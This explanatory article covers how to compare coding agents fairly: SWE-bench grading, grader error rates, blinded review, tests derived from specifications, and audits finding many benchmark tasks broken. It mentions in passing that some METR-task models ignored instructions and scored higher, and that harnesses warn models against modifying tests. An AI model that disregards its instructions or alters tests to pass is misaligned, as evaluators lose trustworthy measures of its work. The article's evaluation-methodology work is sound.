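# Comparing Coding Agents Fairly with Blind Graders and Specification-Based Tests

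## How the work of a coding agent is graded

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code through tools until it submits a change. Companies and researchers compare coding agents by setting them the same programming tasks and grading the code they submit. The grade can come from automated tests, a second language model that reads the code, or a human reviewer. All three make mistakes, some of which favour one agent over another. It helps to derive the tests from the specification, meaning everything the agent learns from its instructions about what the code must do. It also helps to blind the graders, so that they don't know which agent wrote the code.

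Evaluators of coding agents compare policies. A policy is the model, harness and settings that together produce the code, and the harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. The harness can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one. A trial is one run of one policy on one task, and it ends in one submission, usually a patch to an existing repository. A model's output varies from run to run, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises several trials per task.

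### One task from start to finish

Several benchmarks share the format that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues set out in *SWE-bench* (2023). They searched about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 open-source Python projects for merged ones that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. They then installed and ran every candidate, which left 2,294 tasks.

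Each task record contains the issue text, the commit just before the human fix, the fix, the tests that came with it, and two lists of test names. The agent receives the issue text and the repository at that commit. The human fix is the reference solution, and the dataset guide on the SWE-bench website labels it "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem". The agent doesn't see the tests either.

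One of these tasks comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy can read tables in a text format called QDP, in which a command such as `READ SERR 1 2` declares that certain columns carry error values. A user complained that Astropy accepted these commands only in capitals, although the QDP program ignores case. The issue text included a small file beginning `read serr 1 2`, the resulting crash, and the result the user expected, a table that included the error values.

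Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, submitted a one-line patch that changed the search pattern from upper-case `READ [TS]ERR` to lower-case `read [ts]err`. The reference solution kept the original pattern and added a flag that makes the match ignore case. It also made the file reader accept a lower-case "no" as a marker for a missing value.

To grade the patch, a script resets the repository to the recorded commit, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the submission and runs the test files. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the script attempts one repair, and a second failure scores zero. The script then checks the results against the two lists:

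- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the reference solution is in place. They check whether the submission fixes the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference solution. They check that the submission has not broken anything that used to work.

A submission resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. The Astropy task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests. Claude 2's patch failed the fail-to-pass test and also broke existing tests, so the verdict was "not resolved". That seems right, since the patch stopped recognising the capitals that had worked before. A submission that handled the commands properly but ignored the lower-case "no" for missing values would be harder to judge. The issue text is about commands, and it is debatable whether it also covers missing values.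 The verdict would depend on whether the hidden test included a lower-case "no".

The pass-to-pass tests catch patches that would otherwise count as successes. In one of the 2023 experiments, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the human fix had edited, and 1,078 of its patches applied. Of these, 136 passed every fail-to-pass test, but 26 of the 136 broke something else. The fail-to-pass tests often provide little evidence that a patch fixes the problem, since the median task has only one, compared with 51 pass-to-pass tests.

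Every test needs an oracle, a way to determine whether the observed behaviour is correct. It can be an expected value, a general property or a reference program. In a task from the algebra library SymPy, a user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test checks that the call returns `2*x/(x-1)`. Anyone could work out that expected value from the report. In other tasks, the oracle is whatever the original developers chose to check when they tested their own fix, and they wrote those tests for colleagues who already knew what the fix was.

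The 2023 models wrote a patch in a single attempt. Agents now work in a loop, so the evaluator has to control more of their environment. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a typical set-up from 2026, on a 500-task version of the benchmark. The model works in a container with a command line and editing tools, taking one action at a time and receiving the result of each. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes all repository history later than the issue, because it contains the human fix. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines.

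### How people first screened the tasks

Jimenez and colleagues selected tasks with automatic filters, first using the record of each pull request and then the results of running its tests. To make the benchmark fairer, one filter dropped tasks whose tests crashed before the fix because a name was missing, since the name a developer gives a new function is nearly impossible to guess. No one had read through the tasks to check whether a competent programmer could pass them.

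In 2024 OpenAI organised that reading with the benchmark's creators. Ninety-three Python developers examined 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each task. Each developer gave a task two scores from 0 to 3, one for how unclear the issue text left the requirements and one for how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three developers' scores and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3 on either measure. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. Counting other defects as well, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample. It drew 500 tasks from the rest and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

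One of the rejected tasks came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` parameter and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent never saw.

One objection from three annotators was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI itself thought the filter was probably too strict. The percentages therefore show how often at least one annotator objected, not how often the tests were unfair. The screen was also lopsided, because annotators had a four-point scale for tests that reject good code but only a free-text box for tests that accept bad code.

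The screening changed the scores. With the best harness OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened one. Easier tasks explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks. The annotators still missed many flawed tasks, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after the audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that a later audit found roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro, the suggested replacement, to be broken.

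### What each kind of grader can see

A test suite checks what the code does on the inputs its writers chose. The result does not depend on the author's name, the style of the code or the reasoning behind it. Tests are cheap to run and usually give the same result when rerun on the same code. However, Anthropic notes that they can fail valid solutions that do not match the expected pattern.

Test-based grading also misses much of what a maintainer would care about. A 2023 submission to Requests, a library for web requests, passed all 6 fail-to-pass and all 75 pass-to-pass tests, but Jimenez and colleagues doubted that a human reviewer would welcome it. The patch used Python's plain `str` conversion instead of the project's own helper function, which covers cases the issue had not mentioned.

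A model grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that judges submissions. The evaluator gives it the issue and the patch, and sometimes the reference solution or a rubric, a weighted checklist written for that task. It can detect a clumsy fix or a neglected helper function. It can also give different verdicts on the same patch, and Anthropic advises checking it against human experts. Some evaluators add the transcript, the full record of the agent's reasoning and tool calls. This helps with judging how the agent worked, but tool names differ between harnesses and may reveal to the grader which policy produced the patch.

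Human reviewers can read the same material, run the code and draw on what they know of the project. They are slow and expensive, but they are the usual standard for checking the other two. A human or model reading the code may also identify its author, rightly or wrongly, from the comment style or a signature in the patch.

### Measuring a grader's mistakes

A grader can make two kinds of error. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong submissions it passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of correct submissions it fails. In an invented example, careful experts have determined which of 100 submissions are correct, and a grader then judges the same 100.

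| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong submissions | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The false-reject rate is 20% (12 of the 60 correct submissions), and the false-accept rate is 15% (6 of the 40 incorrect ones). The false-accept rate is different from the share of passing submissions that are incorrect, which is 6 of 54, or 11%. The reported pass rate is 54%, and the true rate is 60%. This 6-point gap understates the grading errors because the 6 false accepts offset half of the 12 false rejects.

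Grader and experts agree on 48 + 34 = 82 submissions. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. If the grader's verdicts had nothing to do with the truth, the two would agree on "correct" with probability 0.60 × 0.54 = 0.324 and on "wrong" with probability 0.40 × 0.46 = 0.184, which makes 0.508 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

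κ = (0.82 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A grader that passed everything would agree with the experts 60% of the time here but have a kappa of 0. Kappa can also measure agreement between two graders, such as two human reviewers, when the correct grades are unknown.

Kappa also depends on the mix of submissions, however. If the same grader, with the same two error rates, graded 90 correct submissions and 10 wrong ones, expected agreement would barely change, to 80.5%, but chance agreement would rise to 68.8% and kappa would fall to about 0.38. This makes kappas from different sets of submissions hard to compare, and the two error rates are more informative wherever someone has established which submissions are correct.

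### Errors that blur and errors that reverse

For a comparison, the size of these error rates matters less than whether they are the same for every policy. If a grader wrongly fails 20% of correct submissions and wrongly passes 15% of incorrect ones, whoever wrote them, both policies' scores are distorted and a true gap of ten points shrinks to 6.5 on average. The better policy still scores higher on average, so the evaluator can detect the difference with enough additional trials.

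A grader is biased when its error rates depend on which policy wrote the code. If it fails policy A's correct code more often than policy B's, for example, B can score higher while writing worse code. Running more trials does not remove this bias, and it makes the wrong result look more certain.

This can happen even when no reader is biased. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which agents were told to reach a stated score but were graded on whether they exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. In a task from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes while it worked. A model without that knowledge could write a sound fix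 and still fail the tests.

The harness can have the same effect. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests, because a model without that instruction might restructure the code sensibly, rename a method and fail hidden tests that use the old name. Two policies with the same model could have different false-reject rates if only one includes that instruction in its prompt.

The two safeguards deal with different sources of such error. Specification-based tests check only for things the agent could have known from its instructions, so it gains nothing by guessing or remembering unstated details and loses nothing by choosing another valid design. Blinding hides which agent wrote the code. This matters for graders that read code, since a test suite runs the same way whoever wrote the patch. Both safeguards are needed, because a reviewer who does not know the author but insists on the reference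 solution's function names will still fail good work, and a reviewer with a fair checklist may still apply it more generously to a favoured model.

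## Deriving tests from a task specification

Suppose an evaluator sets several agents a small task. The repository contains a function called `parse_duration` that so far only raises `NotImplementedError`, and the agents receive this description:

> Complete `parse_duration(text)`. It takes a duration such as "1h30m" and returns the number of seconds. A duration is a whole number of hours (`h`), a whole number of minutes (`m`), or hours followed by minutes. The function must raise an error for any other text.

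The evaluator holds back a reference solution in Python:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    match = re.fullmatch(r"(?:(\d+)h)?(?:(\d+)m)?", text)
    if not text or not match:
        raise ValueError("invalid duration: " + text)
    hours, minutes = match.groups(default="0")
    return int(hours) * 3600 + int(minutes) * 60
```

A fair test calls the function on "1h30m" and checks that it returns 5400, because anyone who has read the description can work out that an hour and a half is 5,400 seconds.

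An overspecified test calls the function on "banana" and checks for a `ValueError` with the message "invalid duration: banana". The reference solution passes, but the description requires only an error, so a correct submission whose message is "cannot read banana" fails.

A missing test is easiest to see from a wrong submission that passes. This one finds every number followed by `h` or `m` and adds them up:

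```python
def parse_duration(text):
    parts = re.findall(r"(\d+)([hm])", text)
    if not parts:
        raise ValueError("bad duration")
    return sum(int(n) * {"h": 3600, "m": 60}[unit] for n, unit in parts)
```

Suppose a function that converts durations to seconds returns 5400 for "1h30m" and raises an error for "banana". Given "1h30", it reads only the "1h" and returns 3600, although the task description requires an error. The function would pass a test suite that tries only "1h30m" and "banana", so the suite also needs a test with an input like "1h30".

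### The test-oracle problem

A short script can produce thousands of test strings for `parse_duration`. Deciding what the function should do with each one is harder, and software-testing researchers call this the test-oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978 and counts 694 publications on oracles and related topics up to 2012. In their view, researchers had made much more progress on generating inputs than on judging outputs.

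"The Oracle Problem in Software Testing: A Survey" sorts automated oracles by the source they use to judge whether a program behaved correctly. A specified oracle compares behaviour with a formal specification. A derived oracle relies on some other source, such as an earlier version of the program. An implicit oracle looks for faults that are obvious in almost any program, such as crashes. An implicit oracle that counts every raised error as a crash would be misleading for `parse_duration`, which should raise an error when given "banana". When no automated oracle is good enough, a person has to judge.

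Barr and colleagues also define two ideals. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so its false-accept rate is zero. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so its false-reject rate is zero. In general, no oracle can be both. For `parse_duration`, checking the exact error message makes the tests less complete, and leaving out the "1h30" case makes them less sound.

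### What the tests, specification and reference solution pin down

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, offer a model that shows where both kinds of fault come from. For a task with tests T, specification P and reference solution G, they write B(T), B(P) and B(G) for the behaviours that each one pins down. In a well-formed task the three sets are nested:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The reference solution is a running program, so it does something definite with every input. The specification settles only part of that behaviour, and the tests check only part of what the specification settles. In the duration task, with a suite that tries only "1h30m" and checks that "banana" raises some error, the sets look like this:

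| Behaviour | Tests check it | Specification requires it | Reference does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1h30m" returns 5400 | yes | yes | yes |
| "1h30" raises an error | no | yes | yes |
| The error message begins "invalid duration" | no | no | yes |

None of the tests check the "1h30" case, which the specification covers. A submission can get any such untested case wrong and still pass, as the lenient function does.

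The specification does not define the error message, so whoever wrote the reference solution had to choose one, and another programmer is free to choose differently. Yao and colleagues call such behaviour incidental, and a submission need not reproduce it.

The boundary of B(P) is not always clear, because a specification also implies things it does not state. If every other parser in the repository raises the project's own `ParseError`, a careful developer might take "an error" to mean `ParseError`. What a reader can infer depends on background knowledge, so the task's author and an agent may disagree about where the boundary is.

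The nesting is an assumption about the task, and it can fail in three ways:

- The tests check behaviour that the specification does not require. These are overspecified tests, and correct submissions fail them.
- The specification requires behaviour that the reference solution lacks. If the evaluator had used the lenient function as the reference, a perfectly good test for "1h30" would fail on it, and the evaluator might throw the test away.
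- The tests contradict the reference solution. This is rare in published benchmarks, because their builders usually run the reference against the tests before release.

### Why one source is not enough

A test writer who has only the specification can misread it. The specification allows any whole number of minutes, so "1h90m" is a valid duration of 9,000 seconds, but someone used to clock times might write a test that requires it to raise an error. Every correct submission would fail that test, even though it looks as reasonable as the others.

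Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, measured how often this happens. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write tests for three small services, such as a room-booking system, from specifications of ten requirements each and without seeing the code. Only 1.9% of the tests had a wrong expectation that made the reference solution fail, but one failed test is enough to reject a program, so these suites would have blocked a correct program in 6 of 15 runs. (The raw count was 13, because Sion and April's test runner called some tests without their arguments.) Once they left out the tests that the reference failed, none of these suites blocked a correct program.

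A test writer who has only the reference solution can run it on many inputs, record the results and require every submission to match. The results accurately record what the reference does, but they don't distinguish behavior the task requires from accidents of the implementation. For instance, a Python reference that parses times with `\d` accepts an hour written with an Arabic-Indic numeral, because `\d` matches digits from every script. A submission that uses `[0-9]` raises an error on the same input. The task's author probably never considered this case, and a test that requires the reference's result would fail the submission over a harmless difference.

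Yao and colleagues cite an earlier tool, PatchDiff, that looks for inputs on which an agent's patch and the reference behave differently. When people reviewed patches that differed, they could confirm only 28.6% as incorrect and could not tell whether most were right or wrong. A difference from the reference therefore justifies a closer look but is weak evidence of a mistake.

### Building the tests step by step

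The remedy is to take the requirements from the specification and use the reference solution only to check the expected results. Yao and colleagues developed their version of this method to audit submissions that had already passed a benchmark's tests, but an evaluator can follow much the same steps before any agent starts work.

1. Split the specification into clauses that a test can check. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPECGUARDBENCH*, keep splitting until a program can violate each clause without violating another, and they copy the clauses from the specification so that nothing from the reference slips in. The duration task has four: the result for hours and minutes together, for hours alone, for minutes alone, and the error for any other text.
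2. Write tests for each clause and note the sentence that supports each expected result. The clause about other text covers endless inputs, so it needs several tests, such as an empty string, "banana", "1h30" and "30m1h".
3. Run the tests on the reference solution. If one fails, find out whether the test or the reference is wrong.
4. Run the tests on the unmodified code. A test of new behaviour that already passes shows nothing about a submission.
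5. Have a reviewer compare each remaining test with the specification and strike out any that the specification does not support.

Each check catches a different fault:

| Candidate test | On the reference | On the unmodified code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1h30m" returns 5400 | passes | fails | keep |
| "1h90m" raises an error | fails | passes | drop, since the expectation is wrong |
| "banana" raises any error | passes | passes | rewrite |
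| "banana" raises a `ValueError` beginning "invalid duration" | passes | fails | the reviewer strikes it out |
| "1h30m" returns 5400 and "1h30" raises any error | passes | fails | keep |

The plain "banana" test passes on the unmodified code because the unfinished function raises `NotImplementedError` on every input, which counts as an error. An agent that did nothing would therefore pass. The last test in the table avoids this by first checking that the function can handle a valid duration, and adding the same check would fix the "banana" test.

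SWE-bench defines fail-to-pass tests as those that fail on the unmodified code and pass on the reference code. The exact-message test for "banana" meets both conditions, although the description does not require that exact message.

Sion and April also found tests of this kind. In one version of their experiment, the model wrote tests, read the code, and then added more tests. Even after they removed every test that the reference failed, two of the resulting suites blocked a correct program. Their faulty tests required a service to accept passwords made of unencodable characters. The reference accepts such passwords, but the specification leaves open whether a service should.

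The reviewer should therefore judge each test without consulting the reference. Otherwise, the reviewer might mistake the exact error message for a requirement because the reference produces it. In Yao and colleagues' procedure, a second model reviews the tests and relies only on the task description to decide what a submission must do.

### A working case: BackendForge

*BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a review agent of this kind to build a benchmark of 56 tasks. In each task, a coding agent writes the back end of a web application, the part that stores data and answers requests. The agent receives a written specification and an OpenAPI contract, a machine-readable list of the requests the service must accept and the responses it must give. The evaluator grades the finished service only by sending it requests, so the agent can organise the code in any way.

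A language model, the test agent, drafted tests from those two documents before any reference solution existed. It had to trace every expected result to the specification or the contract. The review agent then compared each test with the same documents. It had to keep a test only if the documents state the requirement directly or make it unavoidable, and reject tests that rely on common practice, an unspecified order of results or knowledge of the reference solution. It was not to reject a test merely for being strict.

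Guo and colleagues give the example of deleting something that does not exist. Some services respond with status code 404 ("not found"). Others respond with 204 ("done, nothing to return") because the item is gone either way. Both are normal designs. If the documents do not specify which code to use, a test that requires one particular code adds a hidden requirement, and the review agent should remove it.

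The process left 7,250 tests. A third model, the code agent, then wrote a reference solution for each task that passed them. To strengthen the suites, the test agent looked for more tests that the reference failed. If the review agent found support for such a test in the documents, Guo and colleagues treated the reference as defective, and the code agent repaired it until it passed the new test and all the earlier ones. This added 640 tests. The review agent rejected 113 candidates, mostly because they depended on reading too much into the task, on unsupported assertions or on gaps in the documents.

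This procedure deals with references that lack required behaviour, which the simpler five-step version can miss. If the reference for `parse_duration` had been the lenient function, a test for "1h30" would have led to a repair instead of being lost. But once the code agent rewrites the reference to pass the tests, the reference no longer provides independent evidence that their expectations are right. A contradiction between two tests would still be found, because one program has to pass both. Otherwise, the fairness of the benchmark depends heavily on the review agent. The 113 rejections show that the review was needed, but not how many unsupported tests it let through.

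The choice of tests matters a great deal because a service succeeds only if it passes every test for its task, about 140 on average. Adding 640 tests made the suites only 8.8% larger, but it cut the success rate of GPT-5.5 from 55.4% to 28.6% and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 58.9% to 17.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from leading by two tasks to trailing by six. Many of the added tests check authorisation, such as whether one user can see another's data, which the earlier suites covered less thoroughly. The second ranking is better founded if the review agent judged the tests well, but it could be worse if the agent let through tests that favour one model's habits. We can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

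### Choosing an oracle

The tests so far mostly compare the result with an expected value, which is the simplest oracle and suits a specification with clear examples. But someone has to know the right answer in advance, and the tests cover only the inputs that person thought of.

Even so, testing against the specification catches far more defects than waiting for a crash. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a project in which a Claude agent wrote a small operating system, the compiler that builds it and the tests for both. Of the 113 defects found in the system, 45 produced no error message. One of these made the letter "b" act as a backspace. A test that typed the command `build` and compared the screen with the expected text caught it, because the screen showed `uild`.

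A property is a rule that a correct program must obey on many inputs. The test writer states the rule, and a tool generates inputs, often at random. For `parse_duration`, one property is that the function must return 3600h + 60m when given the text made of h, "h", m and "m", for any whole numbers h and m. Another is that cutting the last letter off a valid duration must produce an error. The lenient function satisfies the first property but breaks the second, because it accepts "1h30", which is "1h30m" without its last letter.

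With properties, the test writer doesn't have to work out thousands of answers, but does have to find rules that follow from the specification. The generator also has to produce the interesting inputs. Completely random strings would almost never include "1h30", whereas cutting valid durations short produces such cases every time.

Some properties also let mistakes cancel out. Suppose an agent writes both `parse_duration` and a function that turns seconds back into text. Converting a number to text and back should return the same number, but it still will if both functions treat an hour as 100 minutes. Monperrus reports a real case in which a faulty multiplication instruction made a program compute the wrong positions in an array. The program used the same wrong positions for writing and reading, so the test passed. The fault appeared only when the program read an array that the Linux kernel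 had written.

Differential testing compares a program's results with those of a reference program. It needs no expected values and works on any input the reference can handle, but the reference must be trustworthy because the test treats its mistakes as correct. The evaluator can avoid many unfair failures by comparing only behavior the specification defines. For `parse_duration`, that means comparing the number of seconds or whether an error occurred, and ignoring the error's type and message. The evaluator must also limit the inputs to avoid repeating the accident with Arabic-Indic numerals.

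An exact comparison is sometimes fair. In the project that Monperrus describes, when the agent wrote a tool to replace an existing one, it could compare their output byte for byte. After removing the old tools, it instead checked that its compiler produced an identical copy of itself when compiling its own source code. This check needs no expected value or reference, but a compiler that repeats the same mistake each time could still pass.

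A formal specification states the requirements in a precise mathematical language, and a program called a prover checks that the code meets them for every possible input, which no finite set of tests can do. However, someone has to write the requirements, and often the code as well, in a suitable language such as Lean. Zhong and colleagues note that this restricts existing formal verification benchmarks to standalone functions and excludes real repositories with their many dependencies.

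The proof also depends on the formal specification being correct. Suppose its author writes the formula 3600h + 60m for valid durations but forgets the clause about other text. The prover would certify the lenient function, which satisfies the formula for every h and m but still returns 3600 for "1h30". If the author types 360 instead of 3600, the prover will reject every correct function. Sion and April treat such errors as part of the gap between what people need and what the specification states, and argue that verification cannot close that gap. A formal specification therefore needs to be checked clause by clause against the original description, just as a set of tests does.

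### How well agents write such tests

Reading a long specification and writing hundreds of tests is slow, so evaluators increasingly give this work to coding agents. *TESTSUITEBENCH* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do it. The agents received detailed specifications, with a median length of about 5,600 words, for 165 command-line programs. They were asked to write a complete test suite for each program without seeing its code or a working copy.

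The benchmark measures whether a suite's tests are valid and whether the valid ones catch mistakes. A test is valid if the reference program passes it. To measure how well tests catch mistakes, Egashira and colleagues made an average of 74 mutants of each program, which are copies with one requirement deliberately broken. A suite kills a mutant if the mutant fails at least one valid test. Invalid tests do not count, since a test that every program fails would kill every mutant. The benchmark's own tests kill all the mutants, so a perfect score is possible.

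In a separate experiment, the same models wrote the programs themselves from the same specifications. The last column of the table gives the share of the benchmark's own tests that those programs passed.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutants killed | Tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
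| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The stronger models understood the specifications well enough to write programs that mostly worked, but their tests missed about half or more of the deliberate mistakes. Unclear specifications do not explain this. When Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the program to experiment with, as well as the specification, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of deliberate mistakes its tests caught barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%.

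Many suites were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol's had about 80% fewer tests than the benchmark's own. They also left out combinations of inputs. For example, one code-search program must accept several files at once, and one of its mutants ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tried two and caught it. Other tests used the right input but checked the output too loosely. Claude Opus 5 asked a program for a script for the Elvish shell and checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so a script for a different shell passed.

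Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning setting from low to its highest increased the share of mutants it killed from 31.3% to 46.5%. Combining the test suites of different models helped less. Claude Opus 5's suite killed 54% alone and 59% when combined with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The quality of the specification mattered more. On 30 programs, GPT-5.6 Sol killed 25.5% of mutants when it worked from the benchmark's specifications and 4.0% when it used the developers' own documentation. Egashira and colleagues had derived the benchmark's specifications from the reference tests and revised them until few failures were due to the wording, so the scores in the table may overstate the agents' ability.

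A suite can also reject correct programs despite a high share of valid tests. In a suite of 600 tests, a validity rate of 96% leaves 24 that a correct program fails, and under an all-or-nothing rule, failing one is enough for rejection. Running the suite on the reference program exposes those tests so they can be removed, but it misses overspecified tests that the reference happens to pass. This benchmark counts them as valid because it has only one correct program to run them on.

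SpecGuardBench can detect some checks that wrongly reject acceptable programs, because it includes acceptable programs other than the reference solution. Zhong and colleagues built its 291 tasks from 13 Python repositories. In each task, the agent receives one requirement, the repository and a reference solution, and writes checks and the inputs to run them on. The benchmark applies the checks to the reference, to a version that violates the requirement, and to at least one different version that satisfies it. All the violating versions pass the project's existing tests, so they are hard to catch.

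Detection is the share of tasks in which the checks reject the violating version. A false alarm occurs when they reject the reference or an acceptable alternative. The checks count as faithful only if they catch the violation without a false alarm.

| Model | Detection | False alarms | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
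| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best test writer by more than seven points on detection alone, but it is level with GLM-5.3 when false alarms are also counted. Faithfulness is more useful than detection for comparing coding agents, because a strict but unfair test distorts the result. Even these figures are upper limits, since checks may reject acceptable programs that the benchmark does not include. The benchmark's labels seem sound. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand, and their agreed judgement matched the labels in 98% of cases.

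When an agent missed a violation, its inputs might never have triggered the fault, or its checks might have been too weak to detect it. Zhong and colleagues distinguished these causes by rerunning the checks on inputs known to expose the violation. About three quarters of the misses remained for Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with about one third for GPT-5.6 Sol.

They also showed the agents the violating version as the reference on 100 of the tasks, without telling them that it was wrong. Faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 points, even though the agents had been instructed to follow the specification and not the code. Claude Opus 5's checks caught the violation in 66% of these tasks when it saw the correct reference, but in only 33% when it saw the faulty one. When their checks rejected the code they had been shown, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually blamed the checks, while GPT-5.6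 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually blamed the code. The latter two still caught most violations, but their checks also included requirements that were not in the specification and rejected the correct program far more often than before.

An evaluator who has a model draft the tests therefore has good reason to withhold the reference solution from the model until the drafts are finished, as in BackendForge. The evidence for this is indirect, because every agent in the SpecGuardBench experiments saw some implementation. But withholding the solution has little downside, since the evaluator can still run the finished tests on it and drop the ones with wrong expectations.

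## Tests that demand more than the specification says

SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it reuse the tests that came with the original fix. The developer who wrote them only wanted to confirm that this fix worked, which is easiest to do by calling the new function by name or checking for the exact value it happens to return. This does little harm inside the project, which will merge only one fix, but a benchmark runs the same tests on many other fixes.

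In one Django task, a date-entry widget crashed with an `OverflowError` when a request contained an enormous year. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly `0-0-0`, although the issue doesn't specify a return value. For other invalid dates, the widget already returns whatever the user submitted. A developer who extended that behaviour to enormous years would fix the crash but fail the test.

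Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe this task and a second one from Django. In the second, a template filter returned an empty string instead of joining a string to a lazy string (text that Django evaluates only when needed). One hidden test adds two lazy integers with `+` without using the filter, so a fix inside the filter solves the reported problem but still fails that test.

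Other tests depend on names that only the original developer could have known. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, and the original developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation` as part of the fix. The hidden tests import that function by name, so if a submission doesn't contain it, the test file crashes on loading and none of its tests run. Neither Jimenez and colleagues' filter against missing names nor the human screening in 2024 caught this task.

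### OpenAI's two audits

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the tasks, so it audited the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

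The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced implementation details, as in the pylint task. In another 26, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. OpenAI called the first kind of test narrow and the second wide. The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous problems.

The original pull request for one of the SymPy tasks fixed three separate bugs in a function called `nthroot_mod`, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

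The 59.4% doesn't extend to the whole benchmark, because it covers only tasks that o3 found hard, and unfair tests are one thing that makes a task hard. The 82 tasks are 16% of SWE-bench Verified. If the reviewers were right, that is a minimum, because the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably may also contain overspecified tests whose unstated details o3 guessed or remembered.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. In July 2026 it published a similar audit of that benchmark, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

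- Investigator agents examined each task with access to the repository, where they could run the tests and look for conventions that might settle an apparent ambiguity. After several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This route led to 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they read the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

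OpenAI rounded this to about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It sorted the flaws into four categories. Overly strict tests enforce unstated details, and underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce. These two categories are the earlier narrow and wide tests under new names. Low-coverage tests let incomplete fixes pass, and misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

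The engineers and the agents chose overlapping categories in 74% of cases. The engineers more often gave a task several labels, and they cited low coverage much more. It was their most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI's conclusion that the agents were conservative is plausible, but the audit has no independent answer key to show whether the engineers were too severe. Both groups reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so the totals leave out any broken tasks it missed.

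Outsiders can't easily settle these questions because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks. Anyone comparing two agents on the sound 70% of SWE-Bench Pro has to work out again which tasks those are.

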